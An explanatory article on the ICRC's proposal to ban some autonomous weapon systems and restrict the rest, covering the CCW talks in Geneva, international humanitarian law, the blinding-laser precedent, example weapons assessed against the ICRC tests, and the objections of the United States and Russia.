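# The Red Cross call for binding rules on autonomous weapons and the states that oppose it

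## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. United Nations documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and they disagree about whether the existing law of war is enough or a new treaty is needed. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works in war zones and helped create much of that law, called for binding rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Most states in the talks favour a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots'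 pact* (2026), the 128 countries involved agreed in November 2026 to develop an instrument over two years, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC (2021) calls a weapon autonomous if no person chooses its specific target. Someone switches the weapon on, and it fires later at whatever sets it off. A missile that a pilot aims at a particular tank is not autonomous by this definition.

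A warship's close-in weapon system is a fast-firing gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Once a crew member activates it, its sensors measure the speed, direction and radar echo of whatever comes near. Software compares those readings with a target profile, a generalised set of sensor readings that represents a kind of target, in this case something small and very fast heading towards the ship. If the readings match, the gun fires. The crew chooses the kind of target, the area of sky and the period of time, but nobody on board selects the individual missile, whose arrival triggers the shot.

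A sailor normally watches the gun and can break off an attack, but it is still an autonomous weapon system (AWS) because it fires without waiting for anyone's approval. Human operators supervise almost all AWS in real time, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC's most detailed legal paper on the subject.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary AWS because the person who lays a mine does not know who or what will set it off, or when. The definition also covers systems on tanks that shoot down incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target such as a military radar.

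A remotely piloted drone is not an AWS as long as an operator picks the target and triggers the strike. Steering itself, or locking on to a target someone has already chosen, does not make a weapon an AWS either. The ICRC also excludes decision support systems, which recommend targets to people, even when they use AI. The test is rather formal here, because an officer who approves a computer's suggestion after a few seconds has still chosen the target, and the weapon that carries out the strike is not autonomous.

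Many remote-controlled weapons could already find and track targets by themselves in 2021, the ICRC pointed out, so a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to let them fire by themselves too. It gave the example of "sentry guns" at certain borders and military bases, which selected human targets autonomously. As far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise the shot, but commercial developers had begun to offer versions that needed no authorisation. Autonomy appeals to armies because a weapon that needs no radio link can continue its attack when an enemy jams the signal.

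States have found it harder to agree on a definition. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that Russia wanted the talks to cover future weapons and "advanced" AI but not existing systems, which would have excluded the ship's gun. India wanted to treat a weapon's capacity to learn, or to redefine its own mission, as a key characteristic. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body that discusses AWS in Geneva, moved closer to the ICRC's position. Its *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still be a LAWS if a human set the target's parameters or if it only damages objects. The draft leaves room to exclude certain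 types of system later.

The group adopted its final report, including a characterisation of LAWS, by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus with the reservation that it took the characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. States now share a working description of the weapons but have not committed to which ones a future rule would cover.

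### The law that already binds the user

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, limits how and against whom the parties to an armed conflict may use force. It applies to autonomous weapon systems (AWS) as it does to any other weapon. It places duties on states and people, and the person who activates an AWS remains accountable for the consequences.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship is a military objective by nature, while a hotel becomes one only while it houses troops. The rule also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through wounds, sickness, surrender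 or capture.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm low. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

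A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful however carefully soldiers use it, if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as IHL requires. To identify such weapons early, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to review each new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review if a change in how the weapon functions, for instance through machine learning, affects how it selects or strikes targets.

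AWS make these rules harder to apply because of timing. A soldier with a rifle can apply them to a person in view, but the user of an AWS must apply them when activating it, to strikes that have not happened yet and objects that perhaps nobody has seen. The ICRC concludes that the user must ensure that every possible strike is lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. A commander can probably do this for a gun on the open sea that fires only at missiles. It is much harder in a city, where people and vehicles come and go between activation and strike. The ICRC's reasoning depends on treating activation as the start of the attack, on the ground that a human can make the legal assessment only before that point. It acknowledges that views differ on when an "attack" begins.

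### The Red Cross and the convention

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is neither a government nor a UN agency. It takes no side in conflicts, and its work led to the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of the law of war. It is influential partly because of this background and partly because of its legal work. It publishes a large study of customary law (the rules that bind states through general practice, even without a treaty), convenes experts and gives governments draft wording. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, Austria once reminded other delegations that the ICRC and non-governmental organisations had been instrumental in creating the convention under which they were meeting.

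Austria had to make the point because Russia was contesting the rights of observers, and the ICRC is only an observer in these talks. It can circulate papers, and it can speak if nobody prevents it, but it has no vote and cannot block a decision. Varella and Acheson (2023) reported in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* that in November 2023 Russia argued that observers should speak only in informal mode.

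The treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), contains mostly procedure. Its rules on weapons are in separate protocols, and states can add protocols as new weapons appear. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. Each state decides which protocols to join. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), listed 128 parties to the convention in March 2025, but only 117 to the protocol on incendiary weapons and 99 to the one on unexploded munitions. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that accepted it.

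The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, including the adoption of a new protocol. Ireland complained in 2021 that this gives "the power of veto to a small number of states", according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Parties tried and failed between 2003 and 2006 to conclude a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, and the ICRC still regretted the failure in its *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021). A report held by UNODA on a recent annual conference on the amended mines protocol shows that the parties had no consensus even on an agenda. Although consensus lets any major military power in the convention block a text, a text that passes has at least the acquiescence of all of them.

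The parties meet every year and, about every five years, hold a review conference where they consider new protocols. The conferences of 2016, 2021 and 2026 have mattered most for AWS. The first review conference, in 1995, produced the precedent that the ICRC now cites.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a short paper addressed to governments, cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as evidence that states can ban a weapon before its use becomes widespread. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), by Doswald-Beck, who was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, gives an insider's history of the protocol.

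In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use laser weapons against people. A few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the proposal, and most others regarded the weapons as science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC convened four meetings of experts to examine whether armies were likely to acquire these lasers, how the beams would affect the eye, and whether existing law already prohibited blinding soldiers with them. The experts disagreed on the legal question, much as states now disagree about autonomous weapons, but the vast majority thought a specific rule advisable.

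By January 1995, 25 countries had supported a protocol on blinding lasers at a preparatory meeting. Only the United States opposed one, but decisions required consensus, so it could block the protocol alone. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, marketed a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. In the United States, a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away was close to production for the army. Governments that had been indifferent began to take an interest. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the review conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it supported negotiations on a ban. States adopted the protocol on 13 October.

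The protocol's wording reflects that bargain. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, a phrase from the Pentagon's new policy. The American delegation took this to include weapons for which blinding was only one function, while the French read "specifically" as "exclusively". The ICRC, which had no vote, urged delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they did. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four spoke against it, and production stayed legal. The protocol exempts blinding as a side effect of other military lasers, such as range-finders. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the protocol has no verification provisions.

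Doswald-Beck called the ban on blinding lasers the first on a weapon before its battlefield use since 1868, when states renounced certain exploding bullets. (The Inter Press Service mentioned unsubstantiated reports of earlier laser use in the Iran–Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia.) The ban is only a partial precedent for AWS. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that blinding lasers had limited military utility. Armies could also give them up while keeping every other laser they wanted, whereas AWS already defend ships and tanks. The parallel is closer for autonomous weapons that target people, because in 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use apart from landmines.

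### From informal talks to eleven principles

The CCW's parties took up AWS at informal meetings in 2014. At the review conference of 2016 they created the GGE, which began work the following year. Every party may attend the group's meetings, as may observer states, international organisations and campaigners. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that the parties deliberately kept the group's first mandate broad. After three years of informal talks, they still had very different views of what the problem was.

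In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, and the CCW's parties adopted them that November. The first affirms that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines, and weapons need a responsible chain of human command. States are to review the legality of new weapons, consider the risk that they could be hacked or acquired by terrorist groups, and build risk assessment into design and testing. States should also consider how the technology might help them comply with IHL, and no measure should hamper its peaceful uses. The principles also state that the machines should not be anthropomorphised and that the CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue.

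Ten of the eleven principles dated from the year before. Under the new one, human–machine interaction "should ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with the law but "may take various forms". The group could not agree on anything more specific. None of the principles bans a weapon or specifies how much control a person must keep. Most delegations spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement", and at its insistence the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from that year's report.

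On 12 May 2021 the ICRC called for legally binding limits on autonomous weapons. It had been asking for internationally agreed limits for four years, but had not taken a position on whether they should be law, policy standards or shared practice.

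## How to judge a weapon by the rules the ICRC proposes

The position the ICRC published that day consists of three recommendations. They can serve as steps for judging a particular weapon, because the third applies only to weapons that the first two would not ban.

1. Can the user sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects? If not, the ICRC would ban it.
2. Did its makers design it to apply force to people, or does its user employ it that way? If so, the ICRC would ban it as well.
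3. Every other AWS stays legal, within limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of the operation, and on the situation of use. A person must also supervise it and be able to intervene.

Diplomats call this combination of bans and limits the two-tier approach. The ICRC repeated in June 2026 that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

### Step 1: unpredictable weapons

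Every AWS is unpredictable to some degree, because its user does not know what will set it off. The ICRC does not propose a ban on that ground alone, but it objects to weapons whose workings nobody can follow, and it mainly has machine learning in mind. For an older weapon, an engineer writes the target profile by hand, such as a certain radar frequency. With machine learning, developers feed the software thousands of examples and it derives its own statistical criteria, which may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. An officer may know that the software found tanks in every trial but not whether it found them by their turrets or by the mud around them, and so cannot predict what it will do in snow.

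Software that continues to learn after activation is even harder to justify, because its criteria can change during the mission and no longer match those the lawyers reviewed.

The legal argument starts from the existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Someone who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot direct the weapon at a military objective or limit its effects. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". Afterwards nobody could explain why it struck a particular person, so it would be hard to hold anyone to account.

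Since the ban would cover use as well as design, a weapon could be allowed in one place and banned in another. Its user has to know how darkness, bad weather and false signals from an enemy affect its sensors. The ICRC points out that users of ordinary guided bombs already need this kind of knowledge, because smoke can block a laser and an enemy can fake GPS signals.

### Step 2: weapons that target people

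The ICRC has an ethical and a legal reason for banning AWS that target people, and one could accept either without the other.

The ethical reason is the loss of human agency, moral responsibility and dignity. A soldier who aims at someone can deliberate and decide not to shoot, even where the law would allow it. When sensor readings trigger the shot, nobody has considered the person who dies, and the ICRC calls the result "death by algorithm". One can object that the officer who activated the weapon decided to kill, and the ICRC itself insists in its later legal paper that the decision to attack is always a human one. The ethical argument therefore depends on the claim that somebody ought to decide whether to shoot this particular person at this moment, and that a general decision to attack is not enough. Not everyone will accept that claim. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider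 each man in it either, although he does choose the trench and the moment.

A person's legal protection from attack can change within seconds and depends on context that no target profile captures. A civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. A soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender makes much the same movements as one about to shoulder it. The ICRC notes that states even disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France regard as surrender and Canada and the United States regard as a wish to negotiate. A commander using autonomous weapons would have to settle such questions before the people concerned had appeared. If an army used these weapons in large numbers and they kept striking the wounded, it might also violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

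*Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, distinguishes "targeting the wrong people" from "targeting people wrongly". Better software might one day reduce the risk of hitting the wrong people, and an army could also reduce it by keeping civilians out of the area. Article 36 objects that anyone found in such a zone would have to show that they were not a target, when the law puts that burden on the attacker. In the organisation's podcast *Machines not targeting people*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) add that an area without civilians can still contain wounded soldiers.

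Moyes, the organisation's managing director, nevertheless concedes in the podcast that existing law does not straightforwardly require the ban, and defends it on moral and precautionary grounds. The concession seems right. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. That is persuasive about present technology, above all in towns, but less so about a future weapon that reliably withholds fire in uncertain cases. A permanent ban therefore needs the ethical argument. Umbrello and Wood offer a legal argument that grows stronger as the weapons improve. They argue that soldiers who face far more capable machines are "in the power" of those machines, and so ought to count as *hors de combat*. If extended far enough, their argument would protect the weaker side in any lopsided battle.

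The precedent for the proposed ban is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. States first tried to restrict mines through the CCW's 1980 mines protocol, which soon proved inadequate. An amended version in 1996 added duties to fence and monitor minefields and limits on how long mines could stay live. Most states still thought this was too little, and in 1997 they banned mines that a person sets off but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC concludes that states can protect people more strictly than objects without giving up the underlying technology, and it credits the landmine ban with a vast fall in the number of victims.

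The parallel with landmines has its limits. States banned mines after decades of casualties. A mine can also lie in the ground for years, whereas a small drone's battery soon runs out. The ICRC acknowledges that some military powers never gave up mines, and it now warns of reversals in the ban.

In 2021 the ICRC also based its proposal on existing practice, saying it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people apart from mines, and it repeated this in 2025. That claim is now doubtful. A UN panel on Libya, in a report reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook, wrote that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down retreating forces in 2020, but its wording leaves unclear which of the two was involved. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reports a Ukrainian arms maker's claim that autonomous drones attacked soldiers near Bakhmut. Toggweiler's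 *Ukraine* describes this as a test two years earlier that killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck. An arms maker has an interest in such a story, but if the claim is true, a ban would come after the weapon's first use, unlike the ban on blinding lasers, which largely came before.

### Step 3: limits on the rest

A weapon that passes both tests can still strike the wrong object or kill bystanders. The ICRC based its remaining limits on what armies already do to avoid this.

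Armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, warships and other objects that are military by nature, because the legal status of these objects hardly changes between activation and strike. The status of other objects can change quickly. A bridge may become a lawful target when enemy troops are about to cross it, and a requisitioned car stops being a lawful target when the soldiers hand it back. Such changes are less likely during a short operation in a small area. A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage if the commander's assumptions prove wrong.

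The limit on situations of use is meant to keep AWS away from civilians. A bus may match a profile meant for personnel carriers, or civilians may be standing next to a real personnel carrier when the weapon strikes it. Both are unlikely on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. Supervision lets someone call off an attack that has become unlawful, if they have time to understand what is on the screen. The ICRC fears that faster weapons will take that time away. Where nobody can intervene, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

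The proposal has become stricter since 2021. Two of its limits would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians. In 2021 the ICRC presented these as examples, introduced by "such as", but by 2025 it listed both as requirements for new rules.

### Every possible strike

In an October 2025 legal paper, the ICRC added to its 2021 position that a commander must assess every possible strike when activating a weapon. To support its view that an attack begins at activation, the ICRC cites the amended mines protocol, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

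The commander has to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes of circumstance, which is impossible if the list of possibilities is open-ended. The limits in step 3 shorten the list. The commander also may not normally weigh the civilian harm from one strike against the military advantage of another. The ICRC makes an exception for strikes that belong together, as when several loitering munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system. If a different weapon would let someone intervene in time to spare civilians, the duty to take precautions may require the commander to use it instead.

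The ICRC thus derives much of its proposal from existing law, which some governments consider sufficient without a treaty.

### Five weapons

A warship's missile-defence gun easily passes the first two steps because its crew understands what triggers it and controls where and for how long it operates, and because it targets weapons rather than people. On the open sea, it also meets the limits in step 3. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) addresses some states' fear that a treaty would ban such systems. Systems on land fit the step 3 limits less easily. Article 36 puts Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, in the same class as the warship's gun, but Iron Dome protects towns, so a rule that confined AWS to places without civilians would exclude it if governments read the rule literally.

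A loitering munition that homes in on enemy radars passes step 1 if its user knows which signals will attract it and whether a civilian radar could send similar ones. It also passes step 2, and its target, a military radar, is a military objective by nature. But it may circle for hours, and in that time the enemy can park a mobile radar beside a block of flats. The user would have to keep the area small and the flight short, and be able to call the weapon back or rely on it to destroy itself.

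An armed sentry gun that fires at people by itself fails step 2, even where there are no civilians, because the ban has no exception for such places. If a guard must approve each shot, the gun is not operating as an AWS. The difference can be as small as one approval step, as in the South Korean Super Aegis II. According to Minor and colleagues, its makers built it to fire without human input, then added the step at the request of customers who worried that the gun might make a mistake. A ban on weapons "designed or used" against people might still cover a gun whose owner keeps the autonomous mode switched off.

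A swarm of drones that learns during use fails step 1, even if it attacks only warships. The drones react to one another as well as to their surroundings, so the swarm can behave in ways that nobody programmed. The ICRC thinks such complex swarms would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature. It does not say this about every swarm, and one that followed fixed, well-tested rules might pass step 1.

The last case is a loitering munition that targets military trucks near a town. Its user may understand it well, and a truck is an object, so the weapon can fall outside both bans. It fails step 3 because many trucks are military only while soldiers are using them, and because civilians are nearby. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike repurposed utility trucks could easily strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. In its view, activating an AWS where civilian vehicles can be expected to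 trigger it is an indiscriminate attack under existing law.

Something similar may have happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, a small Russian drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. If the investigators are right, the attack would have broken two of the limits however good the software was, because a petrol station is not military by nature and this one stood in a city.

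### What a small error rate does

To see how mistakes add up, suppose a weapon recognises 95% of military trucks, mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for them, and strikes every vehicle it identifies as a military truck. Suppose also that a naval version has the same error rates.

| Mission | Military targets | Civilian vehicles or ships | Correct strikes, on average | Wrong strikes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
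| Trucks, short mission | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Trucks, longer mission | 10 | 4,000 | 9.5 | 40 |
| Warships | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

In the short mission, about half of the strikes are wrong, although the software misjudges only one civilian vehicle in a hundred, because civilian vehicles outnumber military trucks a hundred to one. In the longer mission, four times as many civilian vehicles pass and the wrong strikes rise to 40, but the weapon destroys no more military trucks. This supports a limit on duration, and also on area, since a wider area would include more traffic. At sea, the weapon makes one wrong strike in twenty missions, only because so few civilian ships are there, which supports the limit on situations of use.

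A cap on the number of strikes would have a smaller effect. If the weapon had to stop after five, it would make two or three wrong strikes in the short mission instead of ten, but about half of its strikes would still be wrong. With supervision, we could no longer assume that every match leads to a strike, because an operator with time to look could veto some.

The error rates are the same on land and at sea, so the figures are not relevant to the type of target. In practice, the ICRC expects fewer mix-ups with objects that are military by nature. The limit also guards against a mistake that recognition rates don't measure. Software can identify a truck correctly and the strike can still be unlawful, because the army returned the truck to a farmer that morning.

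### Where the tests are vague

The user of the truck weapon can predict that it will make about ten wrong strikes, but not which vehicles it will hit. It is unclear whether that counts as understanding its effects "sufficiently". The ICRC seems inclined to say it does not, because it doubts that a commander who knows only probabilities, as with a complex swarm, can reasonably anticipate the effects. But artillery also has an error rate, so a weapon cannot be disqualified just because its effects can be predicted only as probabilities.

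The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, contains a more precise draft, under which the user must understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, in particular what will trigger it. The user must also be able to predict and limit its effects. The standard in the attached explanation is "a reasonable degree of certainty", which is hardly more exact than "sufficiently". Article 36 thinks a treaty should stay general on this point. It argues that whether soldiers can sufficiently understand a machine-learned profile of an enemy tank depends on how the particular software works, and that states should find out case by case, including in their weapon reviews. Such a rule would not go out of date quickly, but each government would decide for itself whether its weapons comply.

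The draft also sets looser limits than the later legal paper on where armies may use AWS. In 2024 the ICRC proposed limits on location, time and situation, "including to avoid concentrations of civilians", but in 2025 it wanted no civilians present at all. Using an AWS in an area with a single inhabited farmhouse might be acceptable under the draft but not under the legal paper.

It is also uncertain whether an attack on a crewed vehicle counts as targeting people. In 2021 the ICRC contrasted weapons that target people with weapons that target unmanned objects such as missiles, which left the status of crewed tanks unclear. A footnote quotes earlier work with SIPRI, according to which the ethical concerns could extend to inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings. Under the test in the 2024 draft, the ICRC would ban an AWS if the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers it, or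 if its target profile represents a person. A weapon whose target profile represents a tank would therefore not be banned, even though it will probably kill the crew. Minor and colleagues likewise leave vehicles and buildings with people inside to other rules.

This line is practical because a ban that covered crewed targets would include weapons that armies already use against warships and tanks. It fits the legal argument better than the ethical one. A tank's status as a military target is fairly stable, but its crew, like infantry, would die from a sensor match that no human had checked. A soldier on a motorcycle is a harder case because the rider makes up much of the outline. Under the draft, whether the ban applied would depend on what the developers had trained the software to recognise, and an outside inspector might be unable to tell.

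## How to decide whether new law is needed: the opposing states' case and the replies

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, also lists India among the main opponents of negotiations (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*). Russia sees no need for new rules, the United States says the time is not right, and India and Israel have mostly asked for more discussion.

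### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has been the firmest opponent of new rules. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2021) opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. In September 2026 its delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that Russia still saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions or bans. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, that the official who assigns the mission is responsible for it, and that Article 36 already obliges states to review new weapons. On this view, faithful compliance with existing law would address the concerns about autonomous weapon systems (AWS).

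Russia accepts that human control is an important constraint, but it wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Its list of options includes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon. These are close to the limits the ICRC wants for weapons it would not ban. But the list also includes reliability, operator training and checks on production, and no state has to adopt any particular option. An army could claim to control a weapon because the factory had tested it well, even if nobody could stop it once it was in use.

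The United States made a more careful argument in its 2024 submission. It also holds that IHL already supplies the framework of prohibitions and regulations, but it concedes that states have not worked out in detail how the rules apply to AWS. It wants them to do that first and then look for gaps, which leaves open the possibility that new law will be needed.

The ICRC derives much of its proposal from existing law, which makes it harder to answer the objection that no new law is needed. If an unpredictable weapon is already indiscriminate by nature, a second ban looks redundant. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the existing rules require, and that a treaty would establish a single interpretation.

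We can test this reply against the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which six states on the other side, including the United States and the United Kingdom, submitted and presented as a clarification of existing IHL. Poland joined them later. The two sides read the law on unpredictable weapons in almost the same way, since the draft allows states to develop only AWS whose effects they can anticipate and control as the law requires.

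The draft and the ICRC's position differ on the armed sentry gun. The draft prohibits weapons designed to target civilians but has no such rule for soldiers. It allows a commander to use an AWS to keep enemy forces out of a place that is itself a military objective, provided that the weapon is reliable enough. The ICRC would ban the gun, and doubts that anyone could use it without a significant risk of breaking existing law. The two also differ on the munition that seeks out army trucks near a town. The draft lets the commander weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, whereas the ICRC would allow the munition only where no civilians are present.

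Competent lawyers apply existing law to the same weapon and reach different answers, so the fact that existing law applies does not settle whether a treaty is needed. A treaty would add most where they disagree and least on unpredictable weapons, though it might add something even there. In September 2026 Brazil complained that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had adopted a text that failed to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Repeating that rule should have been easy if every government regarded it as settled. The omission is not conclusive evidence that some governments doubt the rule, since a government may accept it and still resist wording that it expects to see again in a treaty.

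The ban on targeting people would add to existing law, not just clarify it. The ICRC acknowledges that existing IHL "does not hold all the answers", and it points out that states have often restricted weapons which the general rules did not absolutely prohibit. Saying that the present law applies in full does not answer a proposal to add to it. Russia does answer the proposal, arguing that considerations of humanity and public conscience cannot be sufficient grounds for a ban. In a paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) also rejected "explainability" and "reliability" as subjective and non-legal categories. But that objection would also count against the rule of proportionality, which Russia accepts, because whether civilian harm is "excessive" is a matter of judgement too.

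Weapon reviews do not close the gap either. Russia stresses that Article 36 prescribes no method and does not oblige states to publish the results, and it wants neither to change. The United States, India and Israel have not joined the protocol that contains the article, although the American military reviews its weapons under its own policy. The ICRC thinks rigorous reviews should already impose many of the limits it proposes. But each government reviews weapons against its own reading of the law, and outsiders usually cannot see its conclusions. Austria warned in September 2026 that having many national approaches could undermine the law.

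### Whether autonomy spares civilians

The United States fears that new bans would hold back a generation of "smart" weapons and favour "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk. Its 2024 submission describes several ways software could help. It can combine data from several sensors to identify a target more accurately. It can also direct a strike at a particular point from a particular angle, instead of at the target as a whole. It can give commanders more information about the area, so they can wait longer before they shoot. A machine is also faster and more accurate than any human gunner against incoming missiles. The United States argues that IHL may even encourage such weapons, and under the draft articles a commander may need to consider using an AWS as a precaution to protect civilians.

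Russia adds that autonomy removes the operator's errors and the effects of the operator's "mental or physical state, moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Russia is partly right, because hatred and fear lead soldiers to commit crimes. But a machine without a soldier's attitudes also lacks the restraint that might lead a soldier not to fire, a possibility the ICRC wants to preserve.

The ICRC replied to the general argument in 2021 that it makes little sense to compare humans with machines, because a human uses the weapon in either case. It said the comparison should be between people who use autonomous weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen and people who use other weapons against targets they have chosen. It concluded that autonomous weapons reduce precision, because the user knows less about what the weapon will strike, and when and where. It added that limits on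 autonomous weapons would not stop armies from using new technology to aim better.

Most of the American examples are benefits of good software that do not depend on leaving out the human choice. Better sensors, exact aim points and more time to think all help an operator who still selects the target. Missile defence does depend on leaving out that choice, because nobody can approve each shot in time, but the ICRC would keep such systems legal, at least where no civilians are present.

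The ICRC's claim that AWS always make it harder to limit the effects of an attack seems too strong when the enemy has jammed the radio link. The army's alternative may then be an artillery barrage, and a munition that recognises tanks might kill fewer villagers than the shells would. The ICRC bases its claim on how the weapons work in general and does not support it with casualty figures. The United States does not offer such figures for its side either. Settling the point would require counts of wrong strikes by both kinds of weapon in similar conditions, which only armies can collect.

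The United States also avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" in its own policies because it distinguishes human control from human judgement. It gives the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike a machine recommends. This operator has control over the weapon but exercises little judgement. The ICRC's proposal would not regulate this arrangement. That is a reason to regulate such systems as well, but it doesn't justify leaving AWS without new rules.

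### What the battlefield shows

Three reports cast doubt on the ICRC's 2021 statement that it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines, though none refutes it. The UN panel's account of Libya, published two months before that statement, does not make clear whether the weapons were operating autonomously. The only source for the Bakhmut report is an arms maker, and the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently heading for a petrol station rather than for people.

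The 2021 statement is therefore no longer a safe premise for a treaty. Autonomous attacks on people have probably occurred, but there is no well-documented public case. The ICRC's emphasis has shifted. Its 2025 legal paper cited the Libya report in a footnote on the widening range of targets. In the March 2026 edition, the ICRC still described AWS as typically striking missiles, radars and warships, but warned that armies were loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and what they target.

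Proof is hard to get because much of the reporting on AI in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and Iran concerns weapons that still involve a person. Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a soldier and then loses the radio link. The drone flies the last stretch by itself, but it is not an AWS, because the pilot chose the target. People on the ground could not tell the difference. An investigator would need the software from the wreck or the records of the army that launched the drone. The United States suggests that automatic logs could improve accountability, and they could if the army that owns them lets outsiders read them.

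These cases support both sides of the argument about new law. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it serves the enemy's military effort, so the Zaporizhzhia attack may well have been unlawful under rules that Russia accepts. Those rules did not prevent the attack, but a treaty that Russia had refused to join would not have prevented it either.

### Whether non-binding measures would do

The United States prefers voluntary commitments. In 2022 it and five allies proposed a set of principles and good practices, and the draft articles followed a year later. Under Article 7 the draft creates no legal obligation, but its contents are fairly specific. States would test weapons rigorously, give operators controls they can readily understand, train them in the system's limits and investigate incidents.

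In February 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on military AI and autonomy. Its ten measures include testing systems throughout their life and being able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by May 2024. The declaration covers every military use of AI, including software that recommends targets to people, while the ICRC's proposal on AWS leaves such software out. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the American worry that a treaty would hamper the countries that comply while failing to address the dangers of algorithms outside autonomous weapons.

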